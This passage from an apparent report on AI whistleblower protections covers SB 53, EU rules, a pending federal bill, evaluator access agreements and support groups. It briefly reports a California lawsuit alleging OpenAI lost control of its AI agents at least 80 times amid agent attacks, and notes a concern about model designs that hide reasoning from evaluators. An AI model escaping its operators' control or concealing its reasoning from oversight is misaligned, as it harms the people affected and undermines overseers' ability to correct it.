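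It is also unclear how much these rules help an employee in San Francisco. The European Commission's AI Office accepts anonymous tips from anywhere, but a European court would have trouble making an American company reinstate someone in California. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have signed the EU's voluntary code for general-purpose models. The code's suggestions for a healthy safety culture include not punishing staff who tell the authorities about serious risks, but this protects staff less than a right to sue would.

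The American bill would close several of these gaps nationwide by covering contractors, former employees and security weaknesses. Legal 500's *Congress Weighs Federal AI Whistleblower Protections For Tech Industry Insiders* (2026) explains that the bill would give whistleblowers six years to bring a claim but offer no rewards. Its main sponsor, Senator Chuck Grassley, tried in late September to pass it by unanimous consent, a shortcut that any senator can block. It was still pending on 5 November. If it does not pass before this Congress ends in January 2027, its supporters will have to introduce it again.

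Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) expects the new Democratic majorities to press for AI safety laws but says divided government makes their timing uncertain. A broader House proposal from June combines whistleblower protections with a three-year block on state regulation of AI development, according to Mondaq's *Congress Takes Aim At AI* (2026). Depending on the final wording, employees could gain federal protections but lose parts of SB 53.

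### Company policies and outside evaluators

A company can protect its staff without waiting for Congress. OpenAI published its policy on raising concerns in October 2024, after the controversy over its exit agreements. Press Herald's *Senator joins growing calls for OpenAI to prove it’s not silencing staff* (2024) reports that a spokesperson had already said the policy protected employees who reported to any government agency. Senator Grassley's staff had asked twice for the employment agreements and not received them, so he could not check whether they matched the policy.

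SB 53 requires large frontier developers to give the employees it covers an anonymous internal reporting channel and monthly updates on what the company is doing about their reports. This addresses part of the problem Near and Miceli described, that people stay silent because they expect nothing to happen. The law can't guarantee a useful answer, and anonymity offers little protection in a small team where only two or three people know about an incident.

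Staff could also take concerns to outside evaluators. Anthropic has told employees to share information with METR except in certain categories, such as model architectures. The fired OpenAI researchers asked for this kind of clear rule. But the exception for architectures would also cover a design that hid a model's reasoning, which is what Balesni was worried about.

The three had feared that OpenAI would use their dismissal as an excuse to drop its outside evaluators, but so far it has not. On 16 November it signed agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire, according to thezvi's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*. But the evaluators get much less than the employee-level access Sam Altman promised in September. They can't read the company's Slack messages, OpenAI limits whom they can talk to, and none of the four assessments checks whether OpenAI follows its own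 safety commitments.

Under its terms, Apollo can't publish what OpenAI staff tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo may say so and explain how the refusal limits its conclusions. The rule guards against rumours and honest mistakes, but it also means that an employee's account of an incident that left few records may never be published. Wang worries that staff will be too frightened to tell the evaluators anything.

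### Groups that help whistleblowers

Two non-profits try to help employees before they decide to speak. The AI Whistleblower Initiative (AIWI) runs a service that lets staff anonymously ask independent experts questions without handing over confidential information. For instance, an engineer could ask whether a certain kind of test failure would be normal at other companies. If so, she avoids taking a pointless risk; otherwise, she has a better reason to speak up.

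Psst, the other group, lets people store what they know in an encrypted online "safe". Its staff look for deposits about the same company or problem and can put the depositors in touch with lawyers and each other. This helps employees who would come forward with at least one other person but not alone. If four such employees know about an incident but have no safe way to find each other, all four may stay silent indefinitely. If two of them make deposits, Psst can connect them so that they can come forward together.

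Neither service removes the legal risk. Copying files into an online safe may breach a contract, and a lawyer can't prevent a dismissal. The groups also campaign for whistleblowers, so they are not neutral about particular cases. Karl Koch, who runs AIWI, wrote *The White House wants AI companies to police themselves* (Koch, 2026) with Psst's co-founder Amber Scorah and another colleague. They accused OpenAI of promising to share information with evaluators and then firing people for allegedly doing so. Their argument is strong if the three researchers shared only what their jobs required, but OpenAI denies that this was all they did.

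A representative survey could show whether AI staff know about these protections and trust them. The July letter calling for a slower pace of AI development is a poor substitute, because its signatories were self-selected and it concerned the pace of research, not reporting channels. Wang counted 1,386 employee signatures and guessed that they came from 8% to 10% of all staff at frontier developers. The letter does show that more than a thousand employees were willing to take a position their employers might dislike, but they did so as a group and before the dismissals.

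### Whether the protections have led to disclosures

No AI employee is publicly known to have revealed a concealed incident because SB 53 or the new European protection made it safe. Coxon used X to announce his views, and the people who described unreleased models in November spoke to Axios journalists. SB 53 covers neither kind of disclosure.

A successful report to a regulator might stay confidential, so the laws could have worked without outsiders noticing. California sued OpenAI on 16 November over its agents' attacks, after an investigation begun in September. The Vanguard USA's *California AG Rob Bonta Sues OpenAI Over AI Agent Attacks* (2026) reports the state's claim that OpenAI admitted losing control of its agents at least 80 times. The state also complained that the company had answered its subpoenas with little more than public information and redacted messages. The case therefore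 doesn't seem to rest on a well-placed inside source, though the state would have good reason to conceal one.

OpenAI's decision in 2024 to release most former staff from their non-disparagement terms may have encouraged some of them to speak. The following year, twelve former employees asked to submit a brief in Elon Musk's lawsuit. Some of them might have spoken without the release, as Kokotajlo did, but under the old terms, anyone who had signed would have risked losing equity they had already earned.
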